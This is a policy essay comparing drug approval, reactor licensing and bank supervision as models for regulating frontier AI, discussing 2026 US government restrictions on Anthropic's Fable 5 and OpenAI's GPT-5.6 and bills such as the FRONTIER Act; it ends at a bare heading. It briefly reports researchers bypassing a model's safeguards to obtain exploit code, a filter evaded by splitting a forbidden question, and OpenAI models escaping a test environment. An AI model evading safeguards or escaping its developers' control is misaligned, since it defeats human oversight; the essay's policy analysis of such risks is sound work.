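A California developer that redacts a published document must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. It does not need an official's approval first or have to file anything like the affidavit the NRC requires. Yet a redaction can change a reader's judgement. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that were missing from the public report.

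SB 53 normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's amended RAISE Act, which otherwise follows California's law closely, allows 72 hours. California defines these incidents narrowly, covering a loss of control that causes death or injury, for example, but probably not the Medicare breach, which OpenAI took weeks to disclose to the Australian agency. SB 53 also requires developers to notify officials but not victims.

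Developers that sign the EU code give the AI Office full model reports but publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The EU AI Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets. This arrangement resembles bank examination more than drug approval, except that a developer may publish its own report.

Securities law also makes some information about risk public. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) describes the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, which warned that the company's products could pose an "existential risk to humanity". Such warnings help investors and protect the company from lawsuits, but they need not reveal whether a particular safeguard works. The disclosure standard is based on what would matter to a reasonable investor, and a danger to outsiders may matter little to the share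 price until something goes wrong.

The Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE), a small American exchange, has proposed standards that would require an annual independent examination of a company's AI risk policies and safeguards, along with public reporting, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US stock markets, publishes such proposals for comment, as it did with an earlier LTSE proposal (SEC, 2019).

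The plan would have an outside examiner check the developer, which California's law does not do. The value of this review would depend largely on what the examiner checked. LTSE's *Listing Standards* presents the exchange's existing rules as principles that each company uses to write its own policies. If the AI standards worked the same way, an examiner might confirm only that a company had followed its own policy, even if that policy was weak. The exchange also has no power over a developer that lists its shares elsewhere or stays private.

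### Between full publication and secrecy

An agency could withhold dangerous details without keeping its whole file secret. Suppose its testers find that a hosted model's biology filter fails when a user splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. The agency could order a repair and give the developer's customers a general warning. After the repair, it could publish the test result, then the method some months later.

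Software security already works roughly like this. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Without a deadline, a developer could keep a finding secret by never finishing the repair. Delay works poorly for an open-weight model, since no repair will reach every copy. Officials might have to keep the method secret indefinitely but publish the conclusion, so that companies running the model could add their own protections.

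Publishing conclusions without methods also keeps test questions out of developers' training data, and classifying the benchmarks would give the most protection. But outsiders then cannot tell whether a pass means anything. Cleared reviewers could examine the full evidence under a duty of secrecy, much as parties to an NRC hearing can read safeguards information. They should be free to publish their overall judgement, including any disagreement with the agency, without the developer's consent. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a different division between public and confidential information, with published hazard levels for models and independent examiners inside the companies to check the matching safeguards.

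Anonymous statistics hide the identities of AI companies less well than those of banks. The FDIC publishes the number and total assets of its problem banks without naming them. At the end of 2022 it counted 39, with total assets of $47.5 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion, so anyone could tell that it was not on the list. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often identify the company behind an anonymous figure. California's yearly summary may have this problem.

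Publishing a notice of every order would show how officials use their power better than any other disclosure would, while revealing the least about how to attack a model. A notice could name the developer and the model, cite the legal ground, describe the type of risk and give the date when the order ends. Officials could delay publication briefly in an emergency, as bank regulators can. The Trump administration has been blocking releases on unspecified criteria, and such notices would have given Congress and the courts something to examine. Officials could still avoid publicity by informally asking a developer to wait. Bank examiners get most of their results through such requests. The law should therefore require a notice whenever an official's request delays a release, even if the request is informal.

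## Agency powers and relations with industry

Banks usually comply with examiners' informal requests because the examiners have stronger powers in reserve. An AI agency that copied a regime's methods without its powers would probably get worse results. The powers differ considerably:

| Power | Drug approval | Reactor licensing | Bank supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand information** | Full trial data with an application; inspections of factories and trial sites | Inspectors at each plant; written answers under oath | Any record or employee, without suspecting a violation |
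| **Refuse entry** | Can stop human trials and refuse approval | Can refuse a construction permit or a licence | Can refuse a charter, deposit insurance or a merger, but seldom a new product |
| **Order changes** | New warnings, further studies, limits on distribution | Changes to a plant, subject to the backfit rule | Correction of an unsafe practice, or more capital |
| **Halt operation** | Can withdraw approval, normally after offering a hearing; cannot order a recall of most drugs | Can suspend a licence, at once if necessary | Can stop a practice by temporary order or close a failing bank |
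| **Remove managers** | Cannot, but can bar people convicted of certain crimes from working for drug applicants | Can bar a person from licensed work | Can remove executives and directors and ban them from banking |
| **Fine** | For a few violations, such as missing a required safety study; most other penalties need a court | For each day of a violation | More than $2 million a day in the worst cases |

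The FDA needs few powers over individuals because a company cannot sell a new drug without its approval. Bank examiners supervise banks that are already operating, so they need a wider range of penalties. An AI agency would need the power to refuse a release. It would also need the power to inspect and halt internal use, because some models are never released.

Each power requires different staff. To refuse a release, the agency needs people who can design and rerun tests of a model's abilities in hacking, biology and concealment. To order a repair, it needs engineers who can tell whether a new filter works and how much legitimate use it blocks. An emergency halt requires someone on duty at night with the authority to order it, and fines require lawyers and hearing officers. In 1989 Congress let the federal bank regulators set their own pay scales so they could compete for staff. An AI agency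 would need at least that freedom, since leading developers pay far more than most banks.

### One decision or years of contact

A drug company earns nothing from a new drug until the FDA approves it, so delay hurts the company. Delay usually benefits a bank, because the bank is already earning money when its examiners object to something. Reactor operators first apply for a license and then deal with inspectors for decades. Drug companies also return to the FDA with new products, often to the same reviewers, because the agency organizes its reviewers by type of disease.

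When a regulator and a firm deal with each other for years, each can make the other's work harder later, so both have reasons to cooperate. An examiner who makes needless demands, for instance, may get less candid answers at the next examination. But an official who will meet the same managers next month may find it easier to accept another promise than to issue an order.

### Capture by money and by outlook

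Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator drifts towards serving the industry it oversees instead of the public. It can happen through money, for example when officials hope for a job in the industry, or through a shared outlook. James Kwak, a law professor, called the second form "cultural capture" in a 2013 book chapter. He argued that officials are more easily persuaded by people they see as members of their own group, higher in status, or part of their social circle.

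Bank examiners are at greater risk than drug or nuclear regulators of adopting the industry's outlook, because they have wide discretion, work in secret and spend years with the same firms. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Staff he interviewed described deference to banks and a fear of speaking up. Interviews cannot establish how much this affected decisions, but the behaviour resembles the later supervision of Silicon Valley Bank.

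There is less evidence that the prospect of private jobs corrupts bank examiners. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) traced the careers of US bank regulators and found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials earn those jobs by being lenient. Banks may pay for people who understand the rules, although that could give officials a reason to favour complicated rules.

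Drug regulation is more exposed to financial influence, since companies' fees help pay for reviews and reviewers' skills are valuable to industry. Bien and Prasad (2016) followed 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies, though this does not show that they had been biased. Pham-Kanter (2014) found more direct evidence of bias in 15 years of votes by the FDA's outside advisers. Advisers with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review voted for it about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for advisers overall. Those with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. An AI agency should therefore worry most about outside experts who take money from a single developer.

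Nuclear inspectors also work beside the same company for years, but published thresholds limit their discretion. The risk of favoring the company is greater when agency headquarters makes an exception. In 2002 the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had let the Davis-Besse reactor keep running largely to spare its owner, FirstEnergy, the cost of an early shutdown, though the NRC's chairman disputed this. If the inspector general was right, officials gave the company's finances too much weight even though no one had offered them a job.

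An AI agency would be exposed in both ways. Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might influence regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems officials consider), and nine mentioned control of information. Officials already depend on developers for expertise. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington while the government tested GPT-5.6, and they stayed to answer questions. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises dedicated staff for joint work and computing power for government testing. This help may improve the tests, but an agency that relies on it may hesitate to offend the company that provides it.

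Compulsory fees would be safer than gifts if developers couldn't choose their regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by the firms it supervised and widely considered more lenient. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis. An AI agency funded equally by five developers would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

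### Rotation, second reviews and later jobs

Agencies rotate officials to keep them from becoming too attached to the companies they oversee. The OCC changes the lead examiners at large banks about every five years, and the NRC generally limits resident inspectors to seven years at a site. Wills recommends five years at most. For officials overseeing AI developers, two or three years might be better because AI models go out of date quickly. But with each move, the agency would lose some knowledge of how a developer works, and an official who knows one company's secrets would begin overseeing a direct competitor.

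Good evidence supports second reviews. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, which allowed Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) to compare their ratings of the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. Failure rates were higher where state examiners were more lenient. The researchers found no sign that the prospect of jobs at banks explained the leniency, but concern for the local economy did play a part. A second examiner is therefore most useful if their loyalties differ from those of the first.

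An AI agency could have a separate office review any decision to close a serious criticism. Asking every developer the same question at once, as bank supervisors sometimes do, would also show whether one team is unusually lenient. Wills suggests assigning an official to argue against the team's conclusion. The European Commission's AI Office could be another check, because it examines many of the same companies' models and has less reason to protect American firms.

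Congress restricted bank examiners' later employment after the lead examiner of Riggs Bank in Washington went to work for the bank. Since 2005, senior examiners have generally had to wait a year before taking pay from a bank whose examination they recently led. Wills proposes a wait of several years. A long ban on working for any AI developer would put off many recruits, since so few companies work at the frontier. A ban limited to companies the official had supervised would be easier to accept, especially if the government paid part of the official's salary during the wait.

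### The advantage to large developers

All three regimes favour companies that can spread fixed costs over more sales. In fiscal year 2026 the FDA charged about $4.7 million to review an application with clinical data, although it can waive the fee for a small company's first application. The NRC charges reactor applicants by the hour, and in 2024 Congress lowered the rate for developers of advanced reactors. Neither the waiver nor the lower rate removes the larger cost of preparing evidence and waiting for a decision. An AI start-up with one model and a year's cash may not survive a delay that a richer competitor could easily afford.

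Banking shows how hard this effect is to measure. An average of more than 100 new banks opened each year between 1990 and 2008, but only seven opened in total from 2009 to 2013. Adams and Gramlich (2016), two Federal Reserve economists, estimated that at least three-quarters of the fall would have happened without any change in regulation, because of low interest rates and a weak economy. Bank supervision can also help the largest banks if lenders think the government will not let those banks fail.

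Technology investor David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He claims the company exaggerates danger to obtain rules that hurt its rivals. A company can profit from a justified rule, so it is better to judge the rule by what it requires of smaller competitors than by whether the company profits. Congress could limit large companies' advantage by publishing the tests applied to models, setting deadlines for decisions and exempting models well behind the frontier.

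Informal regulation can favour large companies too. A start-up could not easily keep a technical team in Washington or offer the government computing power. But large developers are also the easiest to target, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both targeted in 2026.

### The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. A week later, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It put Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, on general sale and released Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

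On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using two of its models, including those living in the United States and its own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check customers' nationality. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

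Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But the government did not publish its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted at the time, so outsiders could not compare the company's account with any official reasoning.

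The lack of an explanation for the order encouraged suspicion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the order as retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Others thought the company had invited it by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed and began a preview with roughly 20 partners on 26 June, according to Quartz (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objects to making this kind of process the long-term default.

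The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models, and that the department could reimpose the controls.

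OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after testing by CAISI and meetings with officials. Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" as a result of these discussions, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). A White House official denied that the government had approved the launch, saying "No such permission is required or granted." Both companies considered the restrictions excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

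### Speech and informal pressure

A licensing law would face a First Amendment challenge, and the closest precedent involved export controls. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued because the government required a licence to publish his encryption program. A trial judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction imposed before publication. But the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the Supreme Court never settled the question.

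Mark and Scher think that training algorithms and text people write with a model are probably protected speech, but that a model's weights are not. They expect courts to uphold an approval law even if some protection applies, as long as the law gives developers fair procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt court review. It also required the censor to go to court and prove its case, whereas in drug law the applicant carries the burden of proof. Courts have relaxed these requirements for licensing that does not judge the content of speech. A law that regulates a model's ability to break into computers would therefore be easier to defend in court than one that regulates what the model writes about politics. A rule that classified AI research as secret would be much harder to defend.

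Informal pressure is difficult to challenge in court. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court let the National Rifle Association pursue a claim that a New York financial regulator had coerced insurers into cutting ties with it because of its views. Under that ruling, officials may try to persuade a company but may not threaten it to suppress speech. A developer told to delay a model would have to show that the government was trying to suppress speech, not responding to a security risk. Ordinary administrative law offers little more help, because a company can generally challenge only a final action with legal consequences, and a request that officials describe as voluntary may not qualify.

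The order to Anthropic was legally binding and would have been hard to challenge. Just Security considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis for the order. Congress exempted most actions under that act from the usual judicial review of agency decisions, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. The department has often used private letters under the act to restrict sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. Export law controls who may receive a technology, which is why a concern about a faulty filter led to a ban on access by foreigners.

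### Presidential control after Trump v. Slaughter

Congress once tried to limit the president's control over some regulators by allowing their removal only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down that protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission by six votes to three, overruling a 1935 precedent on which many independent agencies relied. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer protect members of commissions that exercise executive power. That power includes making rules for private companies and suing to enforce them, both of which an AI regulator would almost certainly do.

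The ruling matters most for the nuclear model. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the dissenting justices named the NRC among the agencies whose leaders the president could now dismiss at will. President Trump had already dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025. The president has always been able to dismiss the FDA's commissioner at will, so drug approval never depended on this protection from dismissal.

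The Federal Reserve, which supervises banks as well as setting monetary policy, is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, the U.S. Supreme Court kept the protection for the Fed's governors because of the central bank's role in monetary policy. Congress could not use this exception by making the Fed the AI regulator. The Court said that Congress may not give the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy", according to Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026). Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in dissent whether all the Fed's existing regulatory powers would pass this test. The Fed's new chair, Kevin Warsh, has said that the Fed's independence does not fully extend to bank supervision, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation.

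Presidents can use this control to protect a favoured developer or punish a critic. To limit this danger, Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority vote, as the Congressional Research Service suggests, which could force the president's appointees to win over a member from the other party. The Service warns that such rules could slow an agency or stop it from acting. One compromise would let a single official order a short emergency halt but require a supermajority to extend it. Congress should also be cautious about copying the bank regulators' power to remove managers, since a president could use it to influence who runs a company.

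The statute would also need to be specific. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in *Slaughter* that agencies' loss of independence might justify reconsidering how much power Congress has delegated to them, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*. A law that merely directed an agency to keep AI safe would be more vulnerable to legal challenge than one that specified the dangers and the evidence required.

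### The same events under the three regimes

Under drug-style approval, officials would have had to judge Fable 5's safeguards before 9 June. They had some basis for this, since the US government was among those that tested the safeguards before launch. After approval, the agency would normally have had to offer a hearing before withdrawing the model. The health secretary can suspend a drug at once, but only for an imminent hazard, and must then give the company a prompt hearing. A secretary used this power against the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. Suspending a model would be hard to justify over a bypass that gave users little they could not get from other models. The agency would more likely have required a stronger filter, a step comparable to adding a new drug warning. With GPT-5.6, officials could have withheld approval, but they would have had to list the deficiencies.

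A regulator modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could have ordered an immediate halt to Fable 5, but it would have had to state its reasons. NRC rules let a company ask for such an order to be suspended if it rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". Officials would also have compared the bypass with the safety file. Anthropic had said at launch that some narrow bypasses were likely, so a licence would probably have specified how serious a bypass had to be before the model was taken offline. GPT-5.6's limited preview resembles a reactor's low-power test. A licence could have set the number of users, the length of the test and the results needed for full release.

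A bank-style supervisor would probably have criticized Fable 5's filter privately and set a deadline for repair. If the danger seemed urgent, it could have issued a temporary order, which the company would have had ten days to challenge in court. The request to OpenAI is more awkward for supporters of supervision, because it closely resembles bank examiners' daily work. A supervisory law would have given the job to trained staff with a defined purpose instead of White House offices, but it would not by itself have made the staff explain the delay.

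The government acted quickly, which the Federal Reserve had failed to do with Silicon Valley Bank. It stopped Fable 5 three days after release, and Anthropic had a new filter within 18 days. That would have been a good result if the bypass was as dangerous as officials apparently feared, but the process offered much less protection if they were wrong. If the law had limited emergency halts to seven days, officials would have had to publish evidence by 19 June or let the model return, instead of keeping it offline until July.

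## Proposals that combine a licence with supervision

Almost every detailed plan for overseeing frontier AI borrows from more than one of the three regimes. A single bill may require tests before release, as drug law does, and inspections inside the company afterwards, as bank regulators do. The plans differ mainly in whether a developer must ever wait for permission, and in what officials can do once it has gone ahead. The word "licence" can obscure these differences, because some plans would license the developer and others each model, while the most developed bill in Congress would license only the outside firms that check developers.

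### The first designs

In 2023 *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards, a way to enforce them, and registration and reporting to keep officials informed. For enforcement, it considered both a supervisory authority and a licence to develop or deploy models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models and could audit them. To hold a licence, a developer would have to manage its risks, test models before release and report incidents. The licence was closer to a bank charter than to drug approval, because it depended on how the company operated rather than on official approval of each model.

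The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, started from the FDA model in *Safe before sale* (2023), but it too combined licensing with supervision. It wanted regulators to examine safety evidence directly and keep evaluating models throughout their life cycle, and it wanted compulsory industry fees to fund this work.

Later bills would assign oversight to particular departments. S. 5616, a 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress, would have created an AI Safety Review Office. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require large developers to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of American and international rules,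 finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored the industry's own practice became law.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a way for the government to test models before release but gave it no power to block their release. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

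The 30 days of government access come before a limited release to partners, which may be well before the model goes on general sale. Suppose a developer plans to release a model to 20 infrastructure companies on 1 September and to the public on 1 October. Government access could begin on 2 August, 60 days before the public release. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft from May allowed up to 90 days before the partner release, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

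Some officials had likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. But Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This clause limits only what officials can do under the order. They still have powers under other laws, and ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable 5 offline.

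The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a voluntary arrangement can become an expected one once most competitors take part. It also points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will meet the threshold, because the criteria are secret and closed to comment from outside government. The order covers only one kind of danger. It does not provide for testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control, and it gives officials no continuing role after release.

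### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In the same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Great American AI Act Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says large developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits. Those that did not comply could face fines and court orders. The draft would also establish CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, in statute and authorize $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to the office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. In exchange, Congress would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year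 preemption of state laws* (2026).

After seven weeks of comments, Obernolte and Trahan reworked the draft's Commerce Department provisions into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, according to Capitol Releases. They narrowed the override of state law and tightened the auditing rules. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary on the bill, adds that they cut the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours and created a public register of the larger developers.

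The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, divides developers into three tiers by computing power, revenue and spending. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time it is released. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, hire an auditor each year to check whether it follows the framework, and regularly send officials a summary of the risks from internal use. A large developer also may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current registration. But, as in New York, registering requires no evidence of safety, so officials could not refuse a registration because a model was dangerous.

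The bill's supervision would apply to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to retain an independent verification organization, a private firm licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would do much of a bank examiner's job, though the developer would choose it. It could see unredacted records, question staff and inspect systems, and it would have to report at least every six months on both released models and those the company uses internally. The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time.

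Verifiers would judge whether a developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it arises in one of a few ways, such as a model helping with weapons or escaping human control, and if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

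This resembles drug law's weighing of benefits against harms, and it might permit a great deal of risk. Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits a year and has a 1% annual chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The benefits exceed the expected annual loss of $10 billion. The bill directs verifiers to consider the probability and size of both benefits and harms, but it does not prescribe this calculation.

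The verifier cannot stop a release. If, for example, a developer gives its model a new tool and the verifier decides that its earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the verifier has seven days to report this to the developer and the Under Secretary. The developer then has seven days to describe its response, and the verifier has another seven to say whether that response is adequate. Customers can keep using the tool throughout. The bill sets no penalty just because the verifier remains dissatisfied, although the department's rules might require some corrections.

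If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only with a fresh finding. Each order must state its basis and the conditions for ending it. The developer can seek a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has the burden of proof, and can then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

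These rules would have forced the government to explain its action against Fable 5, and might have prevented it. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information already available elsewhere, and Anthropic found that other models could reproduce the exploit that worried officials. The emergency procedure would also be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would curb improvised orders, but officials would have no way under the bill to delay a model whose danger is serious and uncertain. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably safe but that the company had not shown it. That conclusion could support a critical report from a verifier, but not a halt.

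### The dispute over private verifiers

In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the bill's reliance on private firms. It argues that licensed verifiers can change their methods as the technology changes, whereas technical standards written into a statute would go out of date. It also expects industry specialists to have more capacity than a government department.

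Americans for Responsible Innovation disagrees about the timing. It argues that the government must do the checking at first, because no private market for this work exists yet, and hand it over gradually if one develops. The bill's timetable illustrates the problem. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write its licensing rules, and the duty on very large developers would begin at least a year after the department licensed the first verifier able to take on a client. Even if the department licensed one on the day its rules were due, the duty would not begin until about 18 months after the bill became law. It would never begin if no suitable firm applied for a licence.

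Verifiers would also face mixed incentives. A firm could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had already reported the failing and recommended an adequate remedy. That gives it a reason to report problems. But it would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct, and it would depend on a few very large clients. Under the bill, the department would write conflict-of-interest rules, and Congress's auditors would report each year on whether the verifiers are independent.

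The bill also seems to provide little for the government office that would implement it. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on LessWrong, makes this criticism in its title. The bill defines the Under Secretary as an official whom the Secretary appoints, and the section-by-section summary lists no budget for the office, whereas the June draft included $100 million a year for CAISI. Even an office that depends on private reports needs staff who can judge their quality.

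State law is the other main point of dispute. The bill would stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside verification and incident reporting, which the California and New York laws cover. The lawyer Charlie Bullock considers Obernolte and Trahan's approach the best federal framework so far but expects it to do more harm than good because it would override state laws. His judgement depends partly on how well the federal office would work, since a weak office would leave developers with less oversight than the states could have imposed.

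The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of September. Eleven other AI bills or related measures cleared committee over the summer, but Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of progress partly to Trump's continued opposition to regulation. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

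### Compulsory tests, shutdown orders and a ban

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate a model before release. Khan points out that the centre could not block the release, and that a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The plan would therefore be weaker than the 1938 drug law, which also let a company proceed if officials did not respond, but allowed them to object. Khan also questions the plan's reliance on private assessors, who would have to build their business from nothing. With only about five frontier laboratories to examine, government testers might be faster and more independent.

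Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the ATOMIC Act on 29 July. It would have the Department of Energy's national laboratories test advanced models only for nuclear risks. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reports that the tests would come before public release and apply to companies that had invested $2 billion in AI over five years or trained a very large model. Testers would check whether a model helps build a nuclear weapon, leaks restricted data, or schemes in connection with nuclear weapons or facilities.

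Energy Department staff are well suited to this work because they already have the classified knowledge needed to recognize a dangerous answer, which a private verifier would usually lack. But the bill is mainly a way for the government to learn what models can do. An aide to Maloy told the Deseret News that it was "not putting guardrails" on AI and that lawmakers would discuss those later.

The AI Kill Switch Act deals with dangers after they appear. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Developers would have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).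 Requiring developers to maintain a working switch would matter even if officials never ordered its use, because OpenAI's own switch failed in September.

Anthropic's October draft bill is closer to the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, in Tom's Hardware, describes a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and says the plan would in effect leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model. This would protect developers from conflicting orders from, say, Commerce and Homeland Security, but no other agency could act if Commerce's leaders favoured the developer.

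Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would prohibit superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also temporarily halt advanced AI development and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected that the ban would make some of today's AI illegal. Even a ban would require supervision, because officials would need tests to decide which models had the forbidden traits and inspectors to find out what companies were training.

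Two plans from November 2026 are at an earlier stage. On 19 November, Jacobs, Maloy and Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published an outline for broader legislation that is not yet a bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The other plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, combines nuclear and banking oversight more directly than any of the bills. Federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies would sort models into hazard levels, as the Energy Department does with nuclear facilities, and set the safeguards each level requires. They would have six months to publish the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards, much as bank examiners and resident nuclear inspectors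 do.

The published scale would help with a problem bank supervisors have, because an examiner could cite a missing safeguard instead of relying only on professional judgement. But the agencies would first need a way to measure each hazard. They could probably grade hacking ability within six months. Grading the risk that a model will escape control would be much harder, since researchers don't agree on how to test for it.

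### A FINRA for AI

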